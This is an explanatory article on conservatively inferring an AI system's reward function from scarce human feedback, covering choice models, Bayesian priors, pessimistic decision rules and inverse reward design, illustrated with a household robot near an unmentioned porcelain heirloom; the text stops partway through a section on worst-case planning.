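# Conservative inference of AI objectives from limited human feedback

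## What does it mean to infer an objective conservatively?

Conservative inference of objectives is a group of methods for AI systems that learn their objectives from people and must act after receiving only limited feedback. The methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns behaviour by trial and error from a numerical signal. A *reward function* determines that signal by giving every outcome or behaviour a number, with higher numbers meaning better. A *policy* is the system's rule for choosing actions, which may assign a probability to each action in each situation. Training searches for a policy that maximises expected total reward. Traditionally, the designer writes the reward function by hand.

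Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what reward function would suit a robot that helps around a house. Writing one is hard because the list of things that matter in a house has no obvious end. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. It will probably knock over a vase in its path, because the reward function gives no value to anything it leaves out. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also damage the electrical sockets or the walls, and listing every possible disruption eventually becomes infeasible.

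*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the *proxy reward*, which the system is given, from the *true reward*, which expresses what people want. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice designs a reward for a mobile robot with lawns and dirt paths in mind. When the robot encounters lava, her reward function assigns the lava an arbitrary value, so the robot may drive straight in. The paper proposes that the robot treat the reward Alice wrote as evidence about what she wanted.

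Inferring an objective conservatively means leaning toward some default wherever the feedback has not settled what the objective is. The running example from here on is a household robot that tidies a living room. Its owner has watched three pairs of short recordings and each time picked the one in which the robot tidied faster. A fragile porcelain heirloom stands on a low shelf, but it appeared in none of the recordings and nobody has mentioned it. The quickest way to tidy takes the robot's arm across that shelf, and all the feedback so far favours speed. The robot's default may be a belief ("disturbing unfamiliar things is probably bad") or a behaviour ("go round, as before").

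### The standard model of choice

Before the robot can learn anything from the owner's picks, it needs an assumption about how her picks relate to what she wants. The usual one goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the true rewards of two behaviours, the chance that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(r(A) − r(B))))

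The number b is the *rationality coefficient*, which measures how reliably the person picks the option with the higher true reward. At b = 0 she picks either option with equal probability. With b = 1 and a reward gap of 2, she picks the better option about 88% of the time, and as b grows that probability approaches 100%. With more than two options, the probability of each is proportional to exp(b × its reward). Researchers call a person who chooses this way "Boltzmann-rational", after the Boltzmann distribution in physics, which has the same form.

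Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a justification for the curve. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some average amount. Of the many patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, meaning it assumes the least beyond what we know, and each size of shortfall corresponds to exactly one value of b. The formula is therefore a reasonable starting point when one knows little about the person. This argument is not evidence that people really choose this way, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that the model has its critics.

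Even if the model is right, comparisons can't determine the zero point or the scale of the rewards. Only differences in reward affect the probabilities, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so adding 100 to every reward has no observable effect. Doubling b and halving every reward also leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Estimating b requires calibration questions for which the person's true reward is already known, which Kaufmann and colleagues call infeasible for most tasks. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard approaches fix b in advance.

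So b is largely the designer's assumption, and it affects caution because it sets how much each answer counts. One summarisation project in the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues gives a rough idea of realistic values. Its researchers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. If every pair had the same reward gap and each researcher followed the formula independently, they would each pick the better summary about 84% of the time, and b times the gap would be roughly 1.65. But this calculation attributes all disagreement to error. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) object to that assumption in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, since evaluators may disagree because they value different things.

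### Other feedback as choice

People also give feedback in ways other than comparing pairs of recordings. Jeon and colleagues showed that many of these fit the same formula once one specifies the options the person was choosing from and the robot behaviour each option stands for.

Suppose the owner guides the robot through the room herself. She chooses one route from all those she could have shown, so the formula applies with a very large set of options. If her route bends around the shelf, that is evidence about the heirloom, even though she never mentioned it. If she instead pushes the arm aside while the robot is working, the options are all the pushes she could have given. Each push stands for a version of the planned movement that bends smoothly through the position it moves the arm to.

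Even pressing a robot's off switch expresses a comparison between two behaviours. If the person does nothing, the robot carries on with its plan. If they press the switch, the robot stands still after whatever it has done so far. Pressing it is therefore evidence that the person prefers the second behaviour. A reward function that a designer writes by hand works the same way. The designer chooses it from all the reward functions they might have written, and each one stands for the behaviour it would have produced in the environments they had in mind. Jeon and colleagues extend this reading to the state of a room before the robot arrives. For example, a pristine carpet across a convenient route suggests that people have been avoiding walking on it. An unchipped heirloom might be similar evidence, if the designer has built the learner to look for it.

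This reading requires the designer to guess the options, because most feedback doesn't state them, and a wrong guess can spoil the inference. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) adds that demonstrations need a very large and possibly infinite set of options, which makes the formula hard to apply directly. Some researchers drop the common formula where it fits badly. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) keep it for comparisons and demonstrations but use separate probability models for ratings and stops. They also describe what each kind of feedback leaves undetermined. For example, a demonstration constrains rewards only along the expert's path, and a stop marks behaviour as unacceptable without indicating what would have been better.

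### Bayes' rule over reward functions

A model of choice runs from rewards to feedback, and the robot needs to go the other way. Bayes' rule does this. Write D for all the feedback received and P(r) for the *prior*, the probability that the learner gives to reward function r before any feedback. The *posterior*, the probability afterwards, is

P(r | D) = P(D | r) × P(r) / (the sum of P(D | r′) × P(r′) over all possible reward functions r′)

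with an integral in place of the sum when the possibilities form a continuum. If the pieces of feedback are independent of one another once the reward is fixed, P(D | r) is just the product of their separate probabilities, and comparisons, pushes and stops can all go into the same calculation. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) traces a standard version of this approach, for demonstrations, to work by Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir in 2007.

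Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the feedback the robot gives even odds to "the owner wants speed" and "the owner wants slow, thorough tidying". Separately, it gives a 5% chance to "disturbing the porcelain figure would be very bad". Let b = 1, and let the faster recording in each pair be 2 points better if she wants speed and 2 points worse if she does not. Each pick of the faster recording is then 0.881/0.119, or about 7.4, times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. Three such picks raise the odds to about 400 to 1, so the robot is nearly certain that she wants speed.

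The heirloom's 5% has not changed, because the posterior stays equal to the prior on anything the feedback doesn't cover. No recording showed the heirloom, so a reward function that protects it and one that ignores it predict the owner's three answers equally well, and the likelihoods cancel. The projects that Kaufmann and colleagues survey use anywhere from tens to millions of labels, but even a million comparisons of tidying speed would leave the heirloom at 5%. Similarly, Alice's test environments contained no lava, so a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same behaviour there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the robot should treat the two as equally likely, whichever one she wrote down.

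In practice the calculation is rarely exact. The sum in the denominator covers more reward functions than any computer can evaluate, and working out how likely a demonstration is under even one of them can require solving a planning problem. Baur and colleagues train neural networks to approximate the posterior. Much other work keeps only the best-fitting reward function, which discards the learner's uncertainty.

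### Where caution can enter

Taking the shortcut across the shelf saves the robot time worth 1 point, but the robot assigns a 5% probability to the figure mattering, in which case crossing also loses 10 points. Going round scores 0. The expected reward of crossing is 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses. A robot that keeps only the *MAP estimate*, the single most probable reward function, also crosses, and with more confidence, because it ignores the 5% chance of a loss and calculates a gain of 1. A designer who wants the robot to go round can intervene in the estimate, the decision or the behaviour.

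The estimate can be made conservative through the prior, or through a penalty that has the same effect when the learner fits a single reward function. With these numbers, any prior probability above 10% that the figure matters gives crossing a lower expected reward than going round, so the robot goes round without any special rule for handling risk. Amodei and colleagues suggest a prior of this kind, arguing that a room people live in is already fairly good by their standards, so a random change to it is more likely to be very bad than very good. A common prior that centres every reward on zero is cautious in the statistical sense, but it pulls the estimated importance of the figure toward zero, and the robot moves its arm across the shelf.

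To be conservative in the decision, the designer leaves the posterior unchanged and changes how its uncertainty affects the robot's choice. Uncertainty hardly affects a robot that maximises expected reward. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* credits Ramachandran and Amir with the result that planning on the posterior's mean minimises the expected loss, so the spread around the mean has no influence on what the robot does. *Pessimism* means scoring an option below its expected reward because the reward is uncertain. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the shortcut's value from 0.5 to about −3.9, so the robot goes round.

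*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a grid-world demonstration in which the agent has a precise estimate of the reward of every tile but one. For that tile, its belief has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. When the agent plans on the mean, it crosses the unknown tile, because it estimates the value of crossing at 8.0 and of the detour at 5.2. When it plans on the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and it takes the detour. The belief about the tile was the same in both runs, so the change in route came from the decision rule alone, though one hand-made grid is little evidence about safety.

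A robot can act cautiously without inferring anything about the heirloom, by staying close to a policy that people already trust or by stopping to ask. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that normally maximises its expected reward but hands control to a mentor's policy whenever that expectation drops too low, and takes it back once confidence returns. For language models, the usual method is to penalise moving away from a *reference policy*, generally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The household robot's designer could similarly keep it close to last month's slower routine. This protects the heirloom only if that routine went round the shelf rather than across it, and even then the robot learns nothing about why it should avoid the shelf.

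A single system can use more than one of these. Casper and colleagues' general scheme for learning from human feedback applies one penalty when fitting the reward model, which limits what the system concludes about people. It applies another when training the policy, which limits how far the system may act on that conclusion. Both are called *regularisation*, so they are easy to confuse. Either can make the system less useful. The robot, for example, estimates a 95% chance that nobody minds about the figure, and if so, every detour wastes the owner's time.

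All three are hard to get right when feedback is scarce. Where people have said nothing, the learner relies on the prior, the degree of pessimism and the choice of default instead of evidence, and the designer cannot tell from the data whether those choices were good. Values that fit no simple formula make this harder. A prior may give the true reward zero probability, a pessimistic rule guards only against the possibilities that the learner represents, and nobody can write down the standard needed to check a default.

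## What does a prior do to the estimate when feedback is scarce?

The owner of the household robot chose the faster recording three times out of three. One way to turn those answers into an estimate, called maximum likelihood, is to find the reward gap between fast and slow tidying that makes them most probable. Under the standard model of choice, this gives the absurd estimate of an infinite gap, because a larger gap always brings the predicted chance of each pick closer to 100%. A single pick would have given the same estimate.

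*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how the estimate can fail when some comparisons are rare. In its example, three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first option with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. With probability 0.27, that single comparison favors the third option, and the fit then places it infinitely far above the first. The other 1,000 comparisons do not correct this error, so a policy trained on the estimate chooses the third option, whose true reward is 0.

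*Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) traces the problem to the uniform prior that maximum likelihood implicitly places on all possible scores. Because scores have no upper limit, nearly all of that prior's weight lies on enormous values. A designer who doesn't specify a prior is therefore still using this bad one.

### A prior as a penalty

Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule turns its product into a sum:

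log P(r | D) = log P(D | r) + log P(r) − log P(D)

The last term does not depend on r, so the MAP estimate is the reward function that maximises the sum of the other two, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) sets out. Now let the prior for a single reward weight w be a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s. Its density is proportional to exp(−(w − m)² / (2s²)), and the logarithm of that is the exponent plus a constant. The MAP estimate therefore minimises

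−log P(D | w) + (w − m)² / (2s²)

With a Gaussian prior of mean m and standard deviation s, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is an ordinary fit to the data plus a squared penalty for moving away from m. Halving s quadruples the penalty. An engineer who adds a squared penalty on the weights to stop a reward model overfitting gets the same estimate as one who assumes a Gaussian prior centred on zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) applies the same idea to demonstrations. If the prior on rewards is Gaussian and every action the expert took was optimal, finding the MAP estimate becomes a convex quadratic programme, which can be solved efficiently. The equivalence covers only the estimate, because a penalised fit does not give the posterior's spread.

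### One reward gap, worked through

Let d be the reward gap between fast and slow tidying, with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and let b = 1. After n picks that all favour speed, the quantity to minimise is n × log(1 + exp(−d)) + d²/2. Setting its derivative to zero gives

d = n / (1 + exp(d))

The left side is the prior's pull toward zero, and the right side is the data's push away from it. The push weakens as d grows because a large gap already predicts the picks. After one pick, the solution is about 0.40, which gives a 60% predicted chance that the owner will choose the faster recording next time. It rises to 0.88 (71%) after the three picks she made, 1.04 (74%) after four and 2.13 (89%) after 20.

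For other values of b and s, the solution satisfies bd = nb²s² / (1 + exp(bd)). The predicted choices depend only on the product nb²s², so doubling b has the same effect on them as quadrupling the number of picks. At b = 2, a single pick brings the prediction to 74%. The strength of a prior therefore depends on how reliable we assume the person to be.

When the robot's prior allowed only two possibilities, a gap of 2 points in one direction or the other, the three picks gave it odds of about 400 to 1 that its owner wants speed. The N(0,1) prior also allows small gaps, under which three picks in a row often happen by chance, so the posterior leaves a probability of about 12% that she prefers slow tidying. Her answers and the value of b are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

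### What the feedback never touches

A realistic reward function has many weights. Suppose the robot scores a behaviour as w_speed × (how fast it tidies) + w_touch × (1 if its arm disturbs the heirloom, 0 if not). The heirloom appeared in none of the recordings, so w_touch drops out of every difference in reward between them. Liu and colleagues describe this kind of fit as a logistic regression on feature differences, which can identify only the directions in the weights that change a reward difference.

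Every value of w_touch fits the data equally well, so when a prior is added, the only term that contains w_touch is its penalty, (w_touch − m)² / (2s²). This is smallest when w_touch = m, so the estimate of w_touch equals m, the prior's mean, however many comparisons of tidying speed the owner answers.

With a prior mean of zero, the robot therefore estimates that disturbing the heirloom does no harm, and its arm goes across the shelf.

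A stronger penalty doesn't help. It shrinks w_speed, perhaps from 0.88 to 0.1, but any positive value still sends the arm across when nothing counts against the shortcut. Shrinking every weight toward zero mostly scales down the rewards, and a robot that maximises expected reward makes the same choices when all its rewards shrink by the same factor.

This result assumes the prior treats the two weights as independent. Suppose instead that the designer believes people who like speed tend not to mind about ornaments, and gives w_speed and w_touch a correlation of 0.3, with both standard deviations at 1. The three picks then move the estimate of w_touch to 0.3 × 0.88, or about 0.26. The robot now estimates that disturbing the heirloom is slightly good, although nobody has told it anything about the heirloom. A negative correlation would protect the heirloom by making the estimate negative. Priors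 over whole functions, which a later section covers, build in such links throughout.

### Gaussian, sparse and informative priors

*Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) suggests a uniform prior when the designer knows only the range of the rewards, and a Gaussian or Laplace prior when the rewards should lie close to particular values. A Laplace prior has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its penalty grows with the absolute value of a weight, while a Gaussian's grows with the square. The Laplace penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so people call it a sparse prior.

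Newman prefers a logistic prior for rankings, which he derives by assuming that, before any evidence, an option's chance of beating the average option is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. This prior has the same effect as adding two invented comparisons with the average option to the data, one won and one lost. If the average option's reward is fixed at zero, an option with n real wins against it and no losses is treated as having n + 1 wins and one loss, so the estimated gap between them is log(n + 1).

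The table gives the MAP estimate of a single gap under each prior, with b = 1 and unanimous picks. The Gaussian and Laplace priors both have a standard deviation of 1. The logistic prior has a standard deviation of about 1.8, which partly explains why its estimates are larger.

| Picks | No prior | Gaussian | Laplace | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 0.40 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 3 | infinite | 0.88 | 0.11 | 1.39 |
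| 4 | infinite | 1.04 | 0.60 | 1.61 |
| 20 | infinite | 2.13 | 2.58 | 3.04 |

Under the Laplace prior, the first two picks don't change the estimate, though by the twentieth the estimate has shrunk less than it has under the Gaussian prior. The Laplace prior suits problems in which most features don't matter and a few matter a lot, but it handles rare warnings badly. If the owner chose just once a recording in which the robot avoided the heirloom over one in which it didn't, the Gaussian estimate of the harm would move by 0.40 and the Laplace estimate would stay at exactly zero.

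All three priors in the table are centred on zero, so none of them protects an heirloom that nobody has mentioned. The designer has to move the centre to protect it. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-person Zero-sum Games* (2014) describes a Gaussian prior as representing uncertainty around a "nominal" reward function, which the designer chooses and need not set to zero. If the prior for w_touch has a mean of −2 and the shortcut saves time worth 1 point, the robot values crossing at −1 and goes round.

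The designer would probably give the same prior to everything unfamiliar in the room, so the robot would refuse to pick up a newspaper from the floor. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, the owner has to answer four questions, all in favour of moving newspapers, to bring the robot's estimate for newspapers back to zero. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the owner has to answer 16. The owner would have to do this separately for each kind of object, unless the prior links them.

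Researchers often default to a uniform prior. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) both do so, though both note that a prior can include knowledge of the domain. But a uniform prior over a symmetric range, such as −1 to 1, also has a mean of zero.

### One number or the whole posterior

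*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, recounts a disagreement about which estimate to take from the learner's posterior. Ramachandran and Amir's method returns the posterior mean. Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim objected in 2011 that the mean averages over many reward functions that contradict the demonstrations, so the best policy under the mean may contradict them too. They recommended the MAP estimate instead.

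An invented case shows how this can happen. The owner demonstrates route A. The posterior gives 60% to a reward function under which A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, and 40% to one under which A is worth 0 and B is worth 3. The mean is 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B, so a robot that plans on the mean takes B, the route she did not show. A robot that plans on the MAP estimate, which is the 60% function, takes A. A designer who wants the robot to copy the owner has reason to prefer the MAP estimate. The mean is right for earning the highest expected reward, because it still counts unlikely possibilities with high stakes.

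*Ranking with multiple types of pairwise comparisons* (2022) warns that MAP estimates also depend on how one writes the parameters. With the uniform prior on the chance p that the owner picks the faster recording, the posterior after three such picks is proportional to p³. It peaks at p = 1, which means an infinite gap. Written as a density over the gap, the same posterior peaks at log 4, or about 1.39, where p is 80%. Probabilities computed from the whole posterior, such as the chance that she prefers slow tidying, are the same whichever parameter is used.

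Under a N(0,1) prior, the MAP estimate and the mean for the unmentioned heirloom are both zero. If the owner had instead answered 400 comparisons about the heirloom and split them evenly, both estimates would still be zero, but the standard deviation would have fallen from 1 to about 0.1. Only the full posterior distinguishes an object that the owner has shown to be unimportant from one that she has never considered, and the cautious decision rules in the next section depend on that distinction. Designers can usually approximate the posterior by sampling. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* draws a large set of likely reward functions by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. The mean, the MAP estimate and the spread can all be computed from that set.

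### When feedback outweighs the prior

The prior adds a fixed term to the calculation, while each new answer adds another term to the likelihood. Statisticians compare the two using Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine a parameter. For a single gap, Liu and colleagues' formula gives each comparison an information of p(1 − p) when b = 1, where p is the predicted chance of one of the answers. This is at most 1/4, and an N(0,1) prior has an information of 1, so the prior counts for at least as much as four comparisons. Questions with obvious answers add much less information, and if p is 98%, it takes about 50 of them to match the prior.

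If the owner picks the faster recording 70% of the time, the estimated gap without a prior is 0.85. With the N(0,1) prior, it is 0.58 after 10 comparisons and 0.81 after 100, so by then the prior has little effect.

Zhu and colleagues state that, without a prior, the estimate converges to the true reward as the number of comparisons grows, provided the learner draws pairs from a fixed distribution. They also show that this guarantee can fail if the distribution changes with the number of comparisons. For any number above 500, they construct a three-option problem in which one pair is compared about once on average, and the fit's excess error is arbitrarily large with probability at least 0.09. A bigger dataset doesn't help if nobody compares that pair. Their remedy gradually replaces people's answers with the model's predictions during training, so that the model learns from pairs with many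 comparisons and largely ignores those with few. For a rarely compared pair, this resembles the effect of a prior.

If a reward function has a prior probability of zero, no amount of feedback can raise it above zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. Suppose the designer gives w_touch a uniform prior between −1 and 1, but breaking the heirloom is actually worth −10 points. However often the owner pulls the arm away, the estimate can't fall below −1. If the shortcut is worth 1 point, the robot would at best be indifferent between crossing and going round.

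### Recovering from a wrong prior

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested how well a learner recovers from a wrong prior. They recorded the faces of 17 people watching a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings. A neural network learned to predict from a viewer's reaction which of the three events had just happened. The learner then had to work out which of six possible rankings matched the objects to their rewards.

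To test six priors, the researchers pooled the network's predictions on recordings it had not trained on and fed them to the learner in random order, 100 times. One prior was uniform, and the others put extra weight on the correct ranking, on its exact reverse, or on the "second best" ranking, which places the passenger correctly but swaps the roadblock and the parked car. The learner eventually reached the true ranking from four of the six priors. The prior that put a probability of 0.9 on the second-best ranking was the hardest to recover from.

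That prior was nearly right, with only the two penalties swapped. The likely explanation is that each reaction did little to separate the second-best ranking from the true one, because the researchers found that people's recorded reactions to losing 1 point and losing 5 looked much alike. If a prior puts 0.9 on one wrong ranking and splits the rest equally among the others, the true ranking starts at 0.02, which is odds of 45 to 1 against it. If each reaction is twice as likely under the true ranking as under the wrong one, six reactions are enough to overturn those odds. If it is only 1.1 times as likely, 40 are needed. How long a wrong prior lasts therefore depends on how well the feedback distinguishes the wrong ranking from the true one, so a small error can outlast a large one.

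Cui and colleagues conclude that the inference is sensitive to the prior, and they recommend a uniform one unless there is a justification for something else. That is sensible when choosing among six rankings if every reaction is evidence about which is right, but it doesn't help with the heirloom, where a uniform prior leaves the expected harm at zero and no feedback corrects it. They also caution that their viewers watched a taxi with a fixed policy, and that learning might go differently if the taxi acted on its current beliefs. It certainly could in the living room, where a robot whose prior makes it avoid the shelf never gives the owner a reason to react.

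### Learning the prior from the comparisons

In *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (ICLR, 2025), Xu, Yue and colleagues try to get a better prior from the data. Like Newman, they work with the chance that a behaviour beats the average one. They give that chance a Beta distribution, whose two parameters, α and β, act in the MAP estimate as invented wins and losses against the average behaviour. Newman's prior is the case α = β = 1.

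Xu and colleagues start every behaviour at that value and then adjust it from the preference data. In the simplest version, each win adds 1 to α and each loss adds 1 to β. For continuous tasks, a neural network predicts α and β, so evidence about one behaviour also informs the estimates for similar ones. A behaviour's distribution stays wide until the behaviour has been compared many times.

This prior is odd because it uses the same answers that later enter the likelihood. In the counting version, a behaviour with a single win over an average opponent has two invented wins, one invented loss and one real win. Its estimated reward is log 3, or 1.10, compared with log 2, or 0.69, under Newman's prior. Counting the answer twice makes the estimate more extreme when evidence is scarcest, so the method's caution has to come from the width of the distribution and from a planner that tries to improve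 its worst outcomes.

The researchers tested the prior separately on two simulated robots, a four-legged Ant and a Swimmer. Each robot heads for a target with a region of random disturbances in its way. A rule generated the comparisons, favouring the behaviour with the higher reward or, when rewards were close, the riskier one. They ran the full method with the learned prior and with a uniform prior, using the same planner, over 100 episodes and four random seeds. All rewards are negative, so values nearer zero are better.

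| Task and prior | Mean reward | Mean reward, worst tenth of episodes | Mean steps in risky region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, uniform | −2,061 | −2,577 | 44 |
| Ant, learned | −1,896 | −2,215 | 22 |
| Swimmer, uniform | −2,711 | −3,856 | 252 |
| Swimmer, learned | −2,913 | −3,498 | 114 |

The learned prior cut the time in the risky region by half or more and improved the worst episodes in both tasks. Mean reward rose for the Ant and fell for the Swimmer, though that fall is within the variation between runs. An ordinary maximum-likelihood method had a higher mean reward than the full method in both tasks (−1,815 and −2,822) but spent about three times as long in the risky region. The reduction in risky steps also depended on the cautious planner. When the team kept the learned prior but planned for the average outcome, the steps in the risky region went back up to 53 and 231.

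Xu and colleagues also report gains with human preference labels in four simulated walking and running tasks, and with two language models. They did not test the uniform prior in those experiments, so the results can't show how much the learned prior contributed. For the larger language model, GPT-4o, as the judge, rated the method's answers better than the untuned model's on 65.7% of 280 test prompts, compared with 59.3% for standard training and 62.9% for another method that also models uncertainty. The gap between 65.7% and 62.9% is about eight prompts.

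The main simulated tests also favour the method by design. The team built the datasets so that behaviours in the risky region were more varied, so each one appeared in fewer comparisons and rarity was a reliable sign of danger. It may not be in a living room, where the robot will meet many unfamiliar objects that nobody minds it moving. And in the counting version, a behaviour that no one has compared keeps α = β = 1, so its most probable reward is exactly average. For the arm crossing the shelf, the learned prior gives the same estimate as Newman's.

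## How does an uncertain estimate become cautious behaviour?

Suppose the household robot can save time worth 1 point by reaching across either of two shelves. One holds the porcelain heirloom, which nobody has mentioned, so the robot's belief about the reward for disturbing it still has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other holds a plastic vase. The owner has answered 400 comparisons about the vase, with the answers split evenly, so the robot's belief about the reward for disturbing the vase also has a mean of 0, but its standard deviation is about 0.1. A robot that maximises expected reward values each reach at 1 point and reaches across both shelves.

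Write the reward of a route as w·φ, where φ lists the route's features (seconds taken, ornaments disturbed), w lists their weights, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The features of a route don't depend on which reward function is true, so

E[w·φ] = E[w]·φ

This is why the posterior's spread doesn't affect the plan, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out. Shrinkage doesn't help either, because halving every reward leaves the robot's choice unchanged. To make the robot treat the two shelves differently, the designer has to change its decision rule.

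### Scoring an option by its bad cases

The simplest pessimistic rule scores each option at its mean minus k standard deviations. With k = 2, crossing the vase's shelf scores 0.8, crossing the heirloom's shelf scores −1, and going round scores 0. The robot therefore crosses the vase's shelf but goes round the heirloom's.

Under this rule, the designer only has to make the robot uncertain about whether disturbing unfamiliar objects is bad, not assume that it is. But the designer still has to guess how uncertain the robot should be. If the prior's standard deviation is below 0.5, the robot crosses the heirloom's shelf as well. The owner's answers can also remove the caution without expressing any preference. After 12 evenly split comparisons about the heirloom, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 and the two routes tie.

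Other rules look directly at the bad cases. The *worst case* is the lowest reward an option receives under any of the reward functions sampled from the posterior. *Value at risk* at the 5% level is the highest reward that the option reaches with a probability of at least 95%. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average over the worst share q of cases, such as the worst tenth. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, calculate it as

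CVaR = max over σ of (σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / q)

where X is the option's reward under a reward function drawn from the posterior. Learners usually represent the posterior by a finite set of samples, so the worst tenth may end partway through a single hypothesis, and this formula handles that case correctly.

The table applies each rule to two options. The first, crossing the heirloom's shelf, has the same odds as before, a 95% chance of gaining 1 point and a 5% chance of losing 9 overall. The second, unpacking an unlabelled box, has a 5% chance of delighting the owner (10 points) and otherwise makes no difference. Declining either option scores 0.

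| Rule | Crossing the shelf | Unpacking the box |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean minus two standard deviations | −3.9 | −3.9 |
| Value at risk, 5% | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | −4 | 0 |
| Worst case | −9 | 0 |

CVaR avoids the mistakes made by value at risk and by subtracting standard deviations. Value at risk favours crossing, and would do so even if the possible loss were 10,000 points, because it ignores how bad the worst 5% of cases are. Subtracting standard deviations makes the robot refuse a harmless box, because a chance of a very good outcome increases the spread just as a chance of a very bad one does.

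The worst case depends on how many reward functions the robot samples. With 20 samples, there is a 36% chance that none of them penalises disturbing the heirloom, in which case the robot crosses. If the belief is Gaussian, the lowest sample keeps falling as the number grows, from about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean with 10 samples to 3.2 with 1,000. Drawing more samples to improve the estimate therefore also makes the robot more cautious.

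Brown and colleagues argue that planning only for bad cases can produce absurd behaviour, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. Their method, BROIL, maximises λ × mean + (1 − λ) × CVaR, where the designer chooses λ between 0 and 1. A car that meets a strange object in the road needs a lower λ than a vacuum cleaner that meets a strange pattern on the floor. With the numbers in the table, the robot crosses the shelf only if λ is above about 0.89. Value at risk is NP-hard to optimise, but in a small environment with known dynamics, BROIL's best policy can be found by solving a linear programme.

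### Inverse reward design

A pessimistic rule is only useful if the robot is uncertain about the right things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues address this problem for feedback in the form of a hand-written reward. Their method assumes that Alice, the engineer who never thought of lava, probably wrote a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. It therefore treats her reward as evidence only about how to behave in that environment.

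Call the reward weights she wrote w̃ and a candidate for the true weights w. Let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. The probability that she would write w̃ if w were true is

P(w̃ | w) = exp(b w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where b is the rationality coefficient, here a measure of how good she is at designing rewards. The normalising constant Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward she might have written, using the behaviour that each would have produced in training. Multiplying by the prior P(w) gives the posterior, up to a constant.

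Leaving out Z(w) would distort the result. Suppose the training environment allows a quick routine and a thorough one, half of the rewards Alice might write lead to each, and hers leads to the quick one. Under one candidate, the quick routine is worth 2 and the thorough one 0. Under another, they are worth 12 and 10. With b = 1, the exponential alone would make the second candidate about 22,000 times as likely as the first, only because it assigns higher values to both routines. Dividing by Z(w) makes the candidates equally likely, which is correct because the quick routine is worth 2 more than the thorough one under both.

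The lava weight cancels from this likelihood because no behaviour in training touches lava, just as the heirloom's weight dropped out of the owner's comparisons. What Alice wrote about grass still affects the estimate because it changed the robot's route in training.

The same reasoning applies to features that always occur together in training. If two sensors both identify the target correctly during training, many ways of dividing the reward between them produce the same behaviour, so the robot remains uncertain which division is correct. This matters if the sensors later disagree, for example because one of them misidentifies another surface as the target.

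Calculating Z(w) exactly is infeasible because it covers an infinite set of rewards and each one requires solving a planning problem. The researchers tried two approximations. One samples a finite number of rewards, solves the planning problem for each and adds up the results, including the behaviour that is best under the candidate w itself. The other replaces the integral over rewards with an integral over trajectories ξ, the paths the robot could take:

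Z(w) ≈ (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^b

This constant comes from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard way to learn rewards from demonstrations. With it, the robot works out how it would behave in training under Alice's reward, then treats that behaviour as b demonstrations from her. The better it assumes she is at writing rewards, the larger b is.

### Planning for the worst sampled reward

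To act on this posterior, the robot samples a set of weights and looks for the trajectory with the best worst case. There are two ways to define that worst case. One picks a single set of weights for the whole trajectory:

choose ξ to maximise min over w of w·φ(ξ)

The other picks the worst weights separately at every step:

choose ξ to maximise the sum over steps of (min over w of w·φ(step))

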